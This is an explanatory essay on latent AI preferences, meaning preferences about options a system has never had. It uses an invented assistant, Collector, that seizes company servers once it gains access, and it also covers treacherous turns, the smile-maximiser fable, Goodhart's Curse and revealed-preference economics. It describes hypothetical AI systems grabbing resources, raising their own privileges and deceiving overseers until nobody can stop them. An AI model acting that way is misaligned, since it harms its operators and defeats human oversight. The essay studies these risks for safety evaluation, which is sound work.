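# Latent preferences over options an AI system has never been able to act on

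## What it means to have a preference that has never shown in behaviour

A latent preference is a preference about something its holder has never been able to do. Most people could say something about how they would spend a hundred million pounds, though none of their purchases so far would show it. In AI safety, the question is whether AI systems can also have such preferences, particularly about money, computing power or influence over people, and whether anyone could tell. Developers judge a system largely by what it does in testing and in use, then connect it to new tools that let it do more. If its good behaviour depended on having few options, that behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do with more, even if the system never deceived anyone.

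An invented example shows how. Two AI assistants work for the same company, and each can do any task it receives well, badly or not at all. The first, Worker, values good work. The second, Collector, values computing resources, which it can get only by pleasing its users. They grant it extra computing time when it does a task well and a little when it tries but does badly. The table gives the value of each action, in points of quality for Worker and units of computing time for Collector.

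| Action | Worth to Worker | Worth to Collector |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task well | 10 | 3 |
| Do the task badly | 2 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Both assistants do the task well. They would also make the same choice if some of the three actions were unavailable, because they rank the actions in the same order. For example, if missing files make good work impossible, both do the task badly rather than sit idle. Suppose a supervisor starts out thinking a given assistant is equally likely to be Worker or Collector, then watches it finish a thousand tasks. The supervisor should still think the two equally likely, because each piece of good work was as certain from one as from the other, which makes the likelihood ratio (how probable the evidence is on one hypothesis compared with the other) 1:1.

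Then the company connects its assistants to the software that manages its servers, which lets them take the servers as a fourth possible action. This is worth 100 to Collector but −5 to Worker, because it would interrupt other people's work. Worker therefore carries on as before, while Collector takes the servers. The first three rows of the table have not changed. Collector did not acquire a new goal, and it was not pretending when it did good work earlier, since that was its best source of computing time. The example assumes that Collector had a settled value for taking the servers before it could take them, and it is an open question whether a real system would.

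### Options and preferences

An option is an outcome an agent can reach by doing something it knows, or could work out, how to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player who stands at the service line with a ball and a racquet, and so "has serving as an option". If the same player is miles from a court with no racquet, she keeps her general ability to serve, but serving is no longer an option. An agent's option set is all the options open to it at a given time. Collector's option set had three members at first and later had four.

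A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another when both are available. A disposition can exist without ever being shown, as a glass is fragile even if nobody has dropped it. In *Preferences* (2019), the philosopher Guala writes that a thing has a disposition when something in its make-up ensures that it behaves a certain way in certain circumstances. We can know that salt dissolves in water without knowing any chemistry. An agent can act on a preference only when it has both options, so a preference is latent if it concerns an option the agent has never had. Collector's preference for the servers over good work was latent until the company connected the software.

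Two people can make the same choice despite opposite preferences, because choice also depends on beliefs. This is a difficulty for some economists of the last century, who hoped to do without dispositions and treat preferences simply as patterns of choice. In Guala's example, Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but goes to Bella Napoli because he believes Vesuvio is closed tonight. Vincent goes to Bella Napoli because he likes it better. Telling Tony that Vesuvio is open would separate him from Vincent. The two assistants, Worker and Collector, are a harder case because they can share every belief about the world and still behave alike until somebody adds an option.

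None of this implies that an AI system feels anything. Guala applies the concept of preference to hiring committees, and to hermit crabs, which tolerate electric shocks for longer in a good shell than in a poor one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), however, philosophers who take preferences to be states of mind deny that machines have them, but accept that a machine's behaviour can be interpreted as choice. A reader who shares that view can read "preference" here as "a stable pattern in what the system would choose" with little loss of meaning.

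One of the two usual ways to find out what an agent prefers is to infer it from the agent's actual choices among available options. A preference inferred this way is called a revealed preference. On the simplest method, an agent ranks X at least as high as Y if it has picked X from some set that also contained Y. The condition that Y was in the set matters because, if Y was never available, an observer learns nothing about Y's place in the ranking from the bare fact that the agent picked X, however often it did so.

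A stated preference is one that an observer infers from what the agent says it would choose. Asking is an obvious way to learn about preferences between things nobody can choose, such as which prize to win in a lottery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can treat the answers as reports from someone with privileged access to their own mind, or as another kind of behaviour. Training shapes a language model's answers along with everything else it produces, so it is safer to start by treating them as behaviour.

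### How a language model comes to have options

Most of the AI systems at issue are language models with tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build them. In pre-training, a model processes an enormous amount of text and other data over weeks or months, while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it to reduce its mistakes. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it further on chosen examples and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Finally, they combine the model with other components, which can include web access and "scaffolding", software that lets a model plan ahead, pursue goals and interact with the world.

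What training leaves behind is a policy, a rule by which the system picks an action in each situation. Reinforcement learning shapes the policy through what the system actually did. If Worker and Collector had gone through the same training on the same three actions, they would have earned the same rewards on every task, and nothing in those rewards would have favoured Worker's values over Collector's. Taking the servers would have drawn no penalty, because neither assistant could do it. (Developers can penalise a model for writing that it would take the servers, but that is training on a different action.)

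### Access and capability

An agent can gain a new option through access or through capability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some diners are choosing among three restaurants within walking distance when the use of a car brings two more within reach. They have gained access if a friend lent them the car, and capability if the car was always theirs and one of them has now learned to drive. For an AI system, access means the permissions, tools and resources that people give it, and capability means what it can work out and carry out with that access. In the Collector example, the company opened the fourth option by granting access. Without that access, Collector might still have taken the servers if it had become skilled enough to find a way in through connections it already had.

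*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) draws much the same distinction. It calls the resources and opportunities open to a system its "available affordances". For example, a system may have the skill to browse the web but no internet connection. Connecting it expands what it can do immediately but doesn't change its skill. The paper also counts what a system can achieve in several steps. OpenAI's GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers, but with a web browser it could find a calculator. A new tool can therefore give a system options well beyond the tool's intended purpose.

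*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes two parts of access, affordances and permissions. A system may be able to read a social media site but lack permission to post there, or it may have permission to post but no connection to the site. The report also describes a realistic counterpart to "take the servers", in which a system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges.

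An AI system that lacks permission to do something may still be able to do it, depending on how the restriction is enforced. If a website's software rejects every post from the system, posting is not an option. If the only obstacle is a written instruction not to post, the system could post anyway, so its obedience is a choice and gives evidence about its preferences that a blocked system's failure to post does not.

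Changes in access are easier to foresee than changes in capability, because a person usually decides on them and can stop to think first. Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing every proposal to change access. Capability can grow without anyone making a comparable decision. In one of their examples, a model training offline on a fixed body of text can only output predictions, yet what it could do with other tools may be increasing greatly. Capability can also rise without more training. In another example, a system that cannot mount cyberattacks may become able to once its standing instructions include the documentation for attack software. *Context disaster*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), treats growing intelligence as the typical source of new options and new material means as the other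 source.

Capability also comes in degrees, which affects what a refusal reveals. Suppose that Collector could always have tried to take the servers, but with only a 5 per cent chance of success, and that it would lose 10 units of computing time if it failed. The attempt is then worth 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 10 = −4.5 units, against 3 for good work, so Collector does the task. At a 20 per cent chance of success, the attempt is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12 units, so Collector tries to take the servers. Its choice changes at just under 12 per cent. Declining at 5 per cent therefore reveals Collector's preference about an attempt with poor odds, but it has never had the option of an attempt with good odds.

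### Four reasons for leaving something undone

An assistant that has never taken the servers may lack the option, as Collector did at first, because it has no connection to them and no way of getting one. In that case, its record contains no choice between taking the servers and leaving them alone.

The assistant may also have failed to notice that it had the option. Perhaps the password to the server software was in a file that it could read but never opened. The standard inference from choice to preference assumes that the chooser considers every available alternative. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) shows how the inference can fail when this assumption is false. For example, someone using a search engine may look only at the first page of results and pick the best item there. They might have liked an item on a later page more, so an observer cannot conclude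 that they prefer the one they picked to all the others.

Unnoticed options fit the definitions a little awkwardly. If the assistant could not have worked out that the password was there, it had no option at all. If it could have but never looked, the option was strictly speaking in its set, but the assistant never weighed it. An observer can then learn no more from its choices than if the option had been missing, so it makes sense to treat preferences about unnoticed options together with latent ones.

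A third possibility is that the assistant knows about the servers, could take them, and declines on the merits, as Worker does. Its choice is evidence of a revealed preference, but only about the option as the assistant understood it. An assistant that wrongly believed the servers were out of service would be in the same position as Tony outside the pizzeria.

Finally, the assistant may decline for now in order to mislead. Imagine a version of Collector that could take one server today, but expects its engineers to respond by retraining it, and so behaves well until it can take them all. This is usually called a "treacherous turn", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Arbital separates it from the simpler case in which an AI's goal stays the same while its options widen. The same article includes an illustration by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky,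 in which a stranger is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion from you instead. Asking the stranger for five-dollar bills on Tuesday wouldn't show which he is, because an altruist and a con man would both hand them over. The likelihood ratio is again close to 1:1, as it was for the supervisor watching a thousand tasks. But the con man hands over the money because of what he plans for Wednesday, whereas the original Collector had no such plan and worked for the computing time it earned that day.

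A preference is latent when the option to act on it is missing or unnoticed. Unlike deception, it may leave no trace in a record of the system's reasoning. A deceptive system has to recognise that its goals differ from its makers', predict how they would react, and keep to a plan. Yudkowsky accepts that a record of an AI's thought processes might capture the first intention to hide something, but the original Collector never formed such an intention. A record of its reasoning might show that it did good work for the sake of computing time, which would be a useful warning. But until the fourth option arrived, its reasoning need not have included any thought of taking the servers.

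## The argument that more options can expose unwanted goals without deception

Collector is one case of a general argument about AI systems. The argument has five premises, and none of them mentions deception.

1. Whatever guides the system's choices also ranks outcomes outside its present option set.
2. Good behaviour on the present options is compatible with many different rankings of those outcomes.
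3. Training did not settle which of these rankings the system has.
4. The system will gain new options.
5. When it does, it will act on its ranking.

If all five premises hold, the system's use of its new options will depend on a ranking that neither its record nor its training has settled. It follows only that the system might do harm, because the premises are as true of Worker, which leaves the servers alone, as they are of Collector. To show that the system probably will do harm, we would need a further reason to think that rankings which fit good past behaviour tend to rank new options badly.

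### What would make each premise false

Premise 1 would be false of a system that had only habits. For example, an assistant might work from an enormous list that pairs each familiar situation with a response but has no entry for servers. If it were connected to the servers, it might do something odd, but this wouldn't expose a preference it already had. Real systems may fall somewhere between this assistant and one that does have such preferences. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, model AI systems as agents with consistent beliefs and values, but accept that the preferences of neural networks may be inconsistent or vary with context.

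Premise 2 would be false if the system had already faced choices in which the rankings favored different acts. If Collector had once been able to take some idle computing time without asking, its supervisor might have learned a lot from what it did. A theorem in the same paper shows how much evidence complete trust would need. A person who trusts an agent completely would let it choose for her in every decision problem, across a rich enough range of possible acts. If she then learned the agent's beliefs and values, she would have to agree with its preferences between any two of those acts. Trusting the agent with a narrow set of problems requires far less, and can be sensible even if its values differ considerably from hers. The supervisor's trust in Collector was reasonable in this narrow way while Collector had only three actions.

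Premise 3 would be false if training had covered the new options, perhaps in simulation, or if the system had generalised from its training as its developers hoped. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that training always leaves room for error, because developers train on a limited sample of situations, and many of the rules that fit the sample don't give the best answer in other situations. But they accept that a model generalises correctly when its built-in biases match the structure of the world. So the fact that many bad rules fit the data doesn't show that training usually finds one. Some writers support the premise with an analogy to human evolution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear whether current research on misalignment will be enough as systems become more capable.

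Premise 4 would not apply to a system whose access and capability both stayed fixed. Freezing access alone might not be enough, because capability can still grow. New options can also benefit a user, even when the system's goals differ from the user's. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, Alice can open three boxes with uncertain contents, while Bob can open the same three and two more that always pay. She does better on average by letting him choose, and would still do so if he charged a modest fee. She could even gain from an agent that tried to minimise her payoff, provided the agent's worst option for her was better than the best option she had herself.

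Premise 5 can fail in several ways. The system may not notice the option, or may judge its chance of success too low, as Collector did at 5 per cent. It may ask permission before taking a new kind of action, or its ranking may change as it learns. Worker's reluctance to take the servers is part of its ranking, so it is not an exception to the premise.

### The smile-maximiser

Arbital's article on context disasters answers the objection, set out by John Danaher, that rigorous testing before release should show whether an AI is safe. It illustrates the problem with a deliberately simple fable. Programmers want an AI that makes people happy, so they train it to produce smiles. (At least one published paper proposed something similar, though its author later reconsidered.) While the AI has few options, it can make people smile only by doing its work well. Later it learns to control simple robots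 and discovers that tickling people also produces smiles. The programmers change its goal to rule this out.

As the AI learns more about people, it finds that heroin would make them extremely "happy" by its definition. It remembers what happened after the tickling and expects the programmers to change its goal again if it gives anyone heroin, so it behaves reassuringly until nobody can stop it. When the AI tickled people, it took the best option it could find and hid nothing. It began to deceive only with the heroin, when it had learned enough about its programmers to predict their reaction.

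Arbital also states the difference in symbols. It calls the AI's possible plans "policies", but "plan" is clearer here because "policy" elsewhere means the rule that training produces.

- V scores outcomes by people's true values. A score of 0 means that the outcome is as good as never running the AI, so a positive score means that running it was beneficial.
- U scores outcomes by the AI's own goal.
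- Π₁ is the set of plans that the AI can devise and understand at time t. Π₂ is the wider set it has at a later time, u.
- P stands for the AI's probabilities about what will happen, and Q for the programmers' probabilities.
- E(P, t)[V given π] is the value of V that the AI expects at time t if it follows plan π. It is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the AI thinks each one is.
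- π₁ is the plan in Π₁ from which the AI expects the highest U at time t. π₂ is the plan in Π₂ from which it expects the highest U at time u.

| Expectation | More options, no deception | Treacherous turn |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers, about the early plan: E(Q, t)[V given π₁] | above 0 | above 0 |
| AI, about the early plan: E(P, t)[V given π₁] | above 0 | **below 0** |
| AI, about the later plan: E(P, u)[V given π₂] | below 0 | below 0 |

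Suppose Collector's good work is worth 5 to the company and losing the servers would cost it 50. Before the connection, Collector's best plan is to do good work, which both it and its supervisor expect to be worth 5 to the company. After the connection, its best plan is to take the servers, which it expects to be worth −50 to the company. Collector is not mistaken about what the company wants, but it chooses by U alone. If the AI's beliefs stay the same, extra plans can never lower the best expected U, because all the old plans are still there, but they can lower V, since the AI is not selecting for it.

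The more patient version of Collector, which leaves one server alone today so that it can take them all later, already expects its plan to end at −50. This changes only the sign of the middle line. In a more detailed version of the formulas, Arbital separates the outcome up to time u, which the treacherous AI expects to be good for people, from the long-run outcome, which it expects to be bad.

The middle line measures foresight, which can occur without deception. If the company announces that it will connect the servers next month, Collector might foresee taking them, yet keep working only for the computing time it earns each day. The middle line would then be negative even though Collector wasn't misleading anyone. Deception also requires the AI to behave well because of what its good behaviour will lead people to believe. Arbital includes this condition in its description in words but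 omits it from its formulas.

Foresight still matters for detection, because an AI can warn of a bad outcome only if it expects one. In the case without deception, if the programmers asked a perfectly honest AI at time t where its plan was leading, its answer would reassure them.

The formulas treat people's values as a single consistent scoring function, which Arbital admits may be a pretence. They also assume the AI's behaviour is coherent enough for U to describe, which is a strong form of premise 1.

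### Why the new best plan may be worse for people

Arbital gives three reasons to expect trouble when an AI gains more plans to choose from. One is that learning may have fitted the AI's goal only to the options it had early on. Maier and colleagues describe a comparable fault in image recognition, where a model trained on natural photographs learned to associate insects with foliage and could fail when an insect appeared against an unusual background. The association worked well enough while insects and leaves appeared together, just as smiles go with happiness while an AI can produce smiles only by being useful.

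Another reason is Goodhart's Curse, Yudkowsky's name for a combination of two older ideas. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of IBM, which once paid programmers by the line of code, making lines of code an even poorer measure of their productivity. The other idea is the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler (2006) identified in decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest is more likely to be one that came out too high.

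The effect grows with the number of options. Suppose all the options are equally good for people, and the AI's score U differs from V by an independent random error for each option, drawn from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). The AI then picks the option with the largest error. With 10 options, that error averages about 1.5 (Smith and Winkler, reproduced in Ben-Haim, 2019, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*). A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives about 2.5 for 100 options and 3.2 for 1,000.

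In this example, U becomes more misleading as the number of options grows, but nobody is worse off, because every option was equally good. People can even benefit if V also varies between options, following its own standard normal distribution. On average, half of the chosen option's score is then real value, and the expected V of the AI's choice rises from about 1.1 with 10 options to 2.3 with 1,000. Arbital mentions a similar counterexample by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, and concedes that nobody has yet convincingly stated when Goodhart's Curse applies.

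The AI's choice is harmful only if large errors fall on options that are bad for people. In one of Arbital's examples, an agent has ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and its estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. The other five would each lose $20, and its estimates of those have a standard deviation of $100. If the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, it will choose a losing one about nine times in ten. Unfamiliar options such as heroin may well resemble the losing actions, since the AI's training included little about such options.

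How often extreme errors occur also matters. Maier and colleagues summarise recent mathematical results on this, including those in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025). Pursuing the measure continues to help if extreme errors are rarer than extreme values of the true goal, but if they are more common, the connection between measure and goal can disappear or reverse. These proofs cover only particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues consider a reversal a plausible default for general-purpose AI, but accept that nobody can check this in advance, because doing so would require a mathematical statement of what people really want.

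Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, asks when maximising an incomplete measure would be worse than doing nothing. In a simple example, people value the sum of happiness and beauty, limited resources force a trade-off between them, and neither can fall below zero. An optimiser that measures only happiness reduces beauty to zero, which leaves a total of about 4.25. That is a loss if the world began with 3 units of each, but a small gain if it began with 2 of each, because there was less beauty to lose. If a new option let beauty fall to −3 on the same trade-off, the optimiser would give up 3 more units of beauty for less than 0.1 of extra happiness, and the total would drop to about 1.3.

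Arbital suggests two ways to limit the damage, either of which would weaken premise 5. An AI could optimise mildly, settling for a plan that is good enough, or it could stay close to kinds of plan that people have already approved. In both cases, the problem could return if "mildly" or "close" is defined wrongly.

### Faults that return by another route

Arbital also argues that developers may correct a fault in only one of its forms. In the fable, they stopped the tickling, but the AI still wanted smiles, so it was drawn to heroin when it learned about the drug. A system that needed one such correction will probably need others, and a more capable version may find faults that its developers never saw.

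Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a similar argument in *Truth and Advantage*, which MIRI published in March 2023. It responds to a draft of Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, from the blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky gives four reasons why apparent success in making AI safe may be misleading, two of which concern good behaviour that might not last.

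The "Lance Armstrong problem" is that an AI that seems to behave well may just have become better at hiding bad behaviour. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean, until an investigation found he had used drugs throughout his career. Suppose developers catch an AI falsifying results, change its training and then find fewer incidents. The AI may have become more honest, or better at deceiving them, or better at judging when they would catch it.

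Karnofsky's "King Lear problem" is whether an AI that behaves well while people are in control will still do so when it could take control itself. In Shakespeare's play, Lear gives his kingdom to two daughters who flatter him, and they turn on him once they have power. Karnofsky compares this with Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. Regulators could test those cars on the road, but nobody can safely give an AI a real opportunity to disempower humanity. The question doesn't depend on deception, and it also applies to Collector, but both of these examples involve deception, as does Karnofsky's account of an AI that calculates that its best strategy is to pass every test.

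Soares thinks this leaves something out. Deceiving its operators could help an AI achieve many goals, and this is a fact about the world, whatever the AI is like. Developers can try to make it untrue, prevent the AI from noticing it, or prevent the AI from using it. To show why the second approach is hard, Soares imagines developers who want an AI to believe that the Earth is flat. At first, giving it flat-earth writings is enough. Later, the AI learns some trigonometry, combines it with a map and the lengths of shadows in two Egyptian cities, and works out the Earth's circumference, as Eratosthenes did. Before then, the AI had no half-formed belief in a round Earth for the developers to train away, only general skills that they could not remove without making it less useful.

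Soares expects the same to happen when developers train an AI not to take advantage of something it knows. They may teach it to "flinch" from certain thoughts, but as it learns to think more abstractly, it may find a way to gain the same advantage without triggering the flinch. Soares compares this with Paul Tibbets, whose mother probably taught him not to hurt people, and who grew up to drop the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The unwanted act may itself be deception, but Soares distinguishes this problem from King Lear's because the AI has not been waiting for a chance to deceive. The problem could also appear in laboratory experiments, but foreseeing it would not solve it, because the skills that cause it also make the AI useful.

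The argument relies on an analogy between discovering truths and finding advantages, which Soares admits to asserting without much defence. A false belief is hard to maintain because many other facts contradict it, but it isn't clear that a restraint is as hard to maintain. Someone who has learned only not to take things from shops may see nothing wrong with online fraud, whereas someone who objects to theft because it hurts the victim will object to the fraud too, however new the method. Soares's warning therefore applies most clearly to an AI that has learned to avoid particular acts without learning to care about the harm they do.

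## What choices among available options imply about options never offered

The argument's second premise was that an AI system's good behaviour on its present options is compatible with many rankings of the outcomes outside them. Economists have worked on a version of this problem since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through what they buy. Their results show how much an observer can learn about a ranking from choices, and what else the observer must assume to infer anything about options never offered.

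### Inferring a ranking from purchases

If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. Under Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference, if she buys basket X when she could have afforded a different basket Y, she must never buy Y when she could afford X. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, describe how later economists strengthened this rule. The weak axiom can miss a contradiction that runs through several baskets, such as X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, so Houthakker's strong axiom of 1950 rules out these longer cycles too. Varian's generalised axiom of 1982 (GARP) also allows for ties. It forbids any chain of baskets in which each is revealed at least as good as the next, but the shopper bought the last one when the first was strictly cheaper.

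In 1967, Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function explains all of them. (A utility function gives each basket a score, and it explains a purchase if no affordable basket had a higher score.) The function must also give larger baskets higher scores. Otherwise, a function that gives every basket the same score would explain any list of purchases, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*.

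One half of the proof is easy. If a utility function explains the purchases, scores can never rise along a chain of revealed preferences, so the chain cannot end at a basket that scores higher than the first. The other half builds a utility function from the data. Let x_t be the basket bought on occasion t and p_t the prices on that occasion. If the purchases satisfy GARP, it is possible to find a number u_t and a positive number λ_t for each occasion so that, for every pair of occasions s and t,

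u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t).

The last part, p_t·(x_s − x_t), is how much more basket s would have cost than basket t at the prices on occasion t. The score of any basket x is then the smallest value of u_t + λ_t p_t·(x − x_t) across all occasions.

For example, suppose a shopper spends £10 a week on rice and beans.

| Week | Rice, per kg | Beans, per kg | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £2 | 4 kg of rice, 3 kg of beans |
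| 2 | £2 | £1 | 3 kg of rice, 4 kg of beans |

In each week, the other week's basket would have cost £11, so her purchases don't conflict. Setting both u's to 0 and both λ's to 1 satisfies the inequalities and makes a basket's score the smaller of (rice + 2 × beans − 10) and (2 × rice + beans − 10).

In week 3, both foods cost £1 per kilogram and she has £7 to spend. The utility function above predicts that she will buy 3.5 kg of each, but other functions fit her record equally well and predict different amounts. GARP limits how much these predictions can differ. Suppose she bought 5 kg of rice and 2 kg of beans. That basket would have cost £9 in week 1, when she chose to spend £10 on 4 kg of rice and 3 kg of beans, so she must prefer the week 1 basket. But she can also afford the week 1 basket in week 3, and passing it over would reveal the opposite preference. Applied to both of her past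 choices, the same reasoning rules out every way of spending the £7 except those with between 3 and 4 kg of rice, whereas her budget alone would allow anything up to 7 kg. Crawford and De Rock explain that further observations can only narrow such a range or leave it unchanged.

Now suppose that in week 3 the shop also starts selling cheese, at £1 a portion. Her record puts no limit on how much cheese she might buy. She could never have bought a basket containing cheese, so she has never revealed that she prefers another basket to one with cheese in it. To apply Afriat's theorem, we can give cheese a price in weeks 1 and 2 that was too high for her to afford. If she then buys cheese in week 3, her purchases satisfy GARP whether she spends a few pence on it or all £7, and the theorem supplies a utility function that explains them. The old limits on rice still hold only if she buys no cheese.

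### Counting the rankings that remain

The same limit applies to choices without prices. Suppose an agent's choices show that it ranks A above B and B above C, and nobody has ever offered it D. In a strict ranking, D could be above A, between A and B, between B and C, or below C. When D is missing, the agent's choice depends only on the order of A, B and C, which is the same in all four rankings. Observations without D therefore fit all four equally well, however many there are.

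For the assistants in the earlier example, A is doing the task well, B is doing it badly, C is doing nothing, and D is taking the servers. An assistant that ranks D first, like Collector, always takes the servers. If D is second, it takes them only when it cannot do the task well. If D is third, it takes them only when the alternative is to do nothing. An assistant that ranks D last, like Worker, would rather do nothing than take them.

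Suppose a system's choices establish its ranking of three options, and two others, D and E, are unseen. D has four possible places in the ranking and E then has five, so 4 × 5 = 20 rankings remain. In general, with n ranked options and k unseen ones, (n + k)!/n! rankings remain. For ten ranked options and five unseen ones, that is 360,360.

These counts aren't probabilities, because the assistant's choices give no reason to think the four rankings are equally likely. One of the four puts D first, but that doesn't mean there is a one in four chance that the assistant prefers D. A supervisor who already had good reason to think that assistants like Worker are much more common than assistants like Collector can still think so, but that reason has to come from evidence other than the assistant's choices among A, B and C.

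### Describing options by their attributes

People do make useful forecasts about new products and services, because a new option usually has something in common with old ones. A forecaster can describe each option by its attributes, estimate from past choices how much weight people give each attribute, and use those weights to value the new option. Suppose an assistant's choices depend only on task success, s, and resources gained, r. The simplest formula is

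value = a × s + b × r,

where a and b are the weights. If the assistant is slightly random and picks better options more often, the frequency of each choice shows how large the differences in value are. The counting argument assumed that each option could go anywhere in the ranking. Here, two numbers fix the place of every option, including new ones.

The forecaster can estimate those numbers only if the attributes differ between the options the assistant chose from. If no option so far has gained the assistant any resources, r has always been 0 and every value of b fits the data. (The same would be true if every option had gained it 4 units, because adding 4b to the value of every option leaves the differences unchanged.) If a = 2, a good piece of work with s = 8 is worth 16. Taking the servers, with s = 0 and r = 10, is worth 10b, so the assistant will take them if b is more than 1.6. More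 tasks of the same kind, however many, would provide no evidence about whether b is above or below 1.6.

Now suppose that resources do vary, but always in step with success, because users reward each unit of success with half a unit of computing time. Then r = s/2, and the value of an option is (a + b/2) × s. The forecaster can estimate a + b/2, but cannot separate a from b. If the total is 2, all of these weights fit perfectly:

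| Weight on success (a) | Weight on resources (b) | Value of good work (s = 8, r = 4) | Value of taking the servers (s = 0, r = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | 16 | −20 |
| 2 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 40 |

Collector resembles the last row because it valued good work only for the computing time. An assistant that fits either of the top two rows would leave the servers alone.

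The forecaster could learn more by letting the assistant choose between its usual good work and a slightly worse result that brings in more resources, with s = 6 and r = 6. The worse result is worth 6, 12, 18 and 24 in the four rows, compared with 16 for the usual work. An assistant that accepts the trade must therefore be in one of the bottom two rows, and the forecaster can learn this without connecting the assistant to the servers. However, the inference assumes that the weights stay the same as the stakes rise. An assistant might care little about two extra units and a great deal about ten. The formula may also lack an attribute that matters, such as harm to other people's work, which was Worker's reason for leaving the servers alone.

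### Forecasting demand for a new railway

The economist Daniel McFadden had an unusually good opportunity to test this method in the early 1970s, when the Bay Area Rapid Transit system, or BART, was under construction around San Francisco. His team surveyed commuters before they could use it, estimated how much travel time, cost and other attributes mattered to them, and went back in 1975 to see how they were getting to work. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, gives the results:

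| Journey to work | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |

The official forecast for BART had been about 15 per cent. The commuters had never been able to take BART, but they had chosen between cars and buses with different costs, travel times and waits, so the team could estimate how much each of these mattered to them.

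McFadden adds that the forecast was partly "right for the wrong reasons", because the team overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport. An earlier report by a colleague, Train's (1977) *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, shows how much this mattered. Train estimated a model from 771 workers before BART opened and used it to predict the choices of a second sample afterwards. The model treated BART as three options, which differed in how people got to the station.

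| Way of reaching BART | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| On foot | 7.53% | 0.63% |
| By bus | 0.82% | 0.94% |
| By car | 3.94% | 5.20% |
| All BART | 12.29% | 6.77% |

The full model therefore predicted nearly twice as many BART passengers as there were. Train then removed the walking option from the model, along with the four people in the sample who had walked to BART. The shares he calculated for everyone else round to those in McFadden's table. The famous match between 6.3 and 6.2 per cent thus excludes walking to BART, which the model had predicted badly, and Train excluded it after seeing the results.

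Train suggests that walking to BART had some important attribute that no earlier way of travelling had. Commuters' earlier choices could not show how much they valued such an attribute, so the model assumed that walking to BART was just like walking to a bus, apart from the attributes it measured. Data collected after BART opened showed that walking to BART was significantly less attractive than the model assumed. Train couldn't identify the attribute. He found no significant difference between how people valued time on the train, waiting or walking and how they valued the same things on a bus journey. He also thought that errors in the data on walking times had contributed to other mistakes in the forecast, and he called his conclusions tentative.

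The BART forecast is encouraging for predicting what an AI system will do with a new tool, provided the tool offers more or less of things the system has already traded against each other. The forecast was fairly good for people who took a bus or a car to the station, but walking to BART apparently differed from past trips in ways that no earlier choice had tested. Taking control of the company's servers may differ from an AI system's past tasks in the same way.

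### The red bus and the blue bus

Train also considered a flaw in the type of model he used, the multinomial logit. If v_i is the value of option i, the model gives the probability of choosing it as exp(v_i) divided by the sum of exp(v_j) over all the options. The odds between any two options therefore depend only on those two, and adding a third doesn't change the odds. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It makes forecasting easy, because the forecaster can add a term for a new option to the sum and leave the other terms as they are.

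The usual counterexample is a city where half of commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company introduces a blue bus, identical except for its colour. The model requires the odds between driving and taking the red bus to stay at 1:1, and the two buses are equally attractive, so it predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option. In reality, half would still drive and the other half would split between the buses. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), which explains why the two economists won that year's Nobel prize, credits Gerard Debreu with first pointing out the problem in 1960.

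A similar mistake could make an AI system look safer than it is. If an assistant values the servers and good work equally, a logit model with those two options gives a 1 in 2 chance that it takes the servers. If the forecaster lists twenty almost identical ways of doing good work as separate options, the predicted chance falls to 1 in 21, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

McFadden and others developed models that avoid the problem by grouping similar options. In a nested logit model, a commuter may choose first between car and bus, and then between buses. Train tried two such models, which overpredicted use of public transport by 35 and 22 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the original model. The flaw therefore explained only part of the error. Grouping also requires the forecaster to know which options people will treat as similar, which is obvious for two buses but much less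 so for an option unlike anything the chooser has had before.

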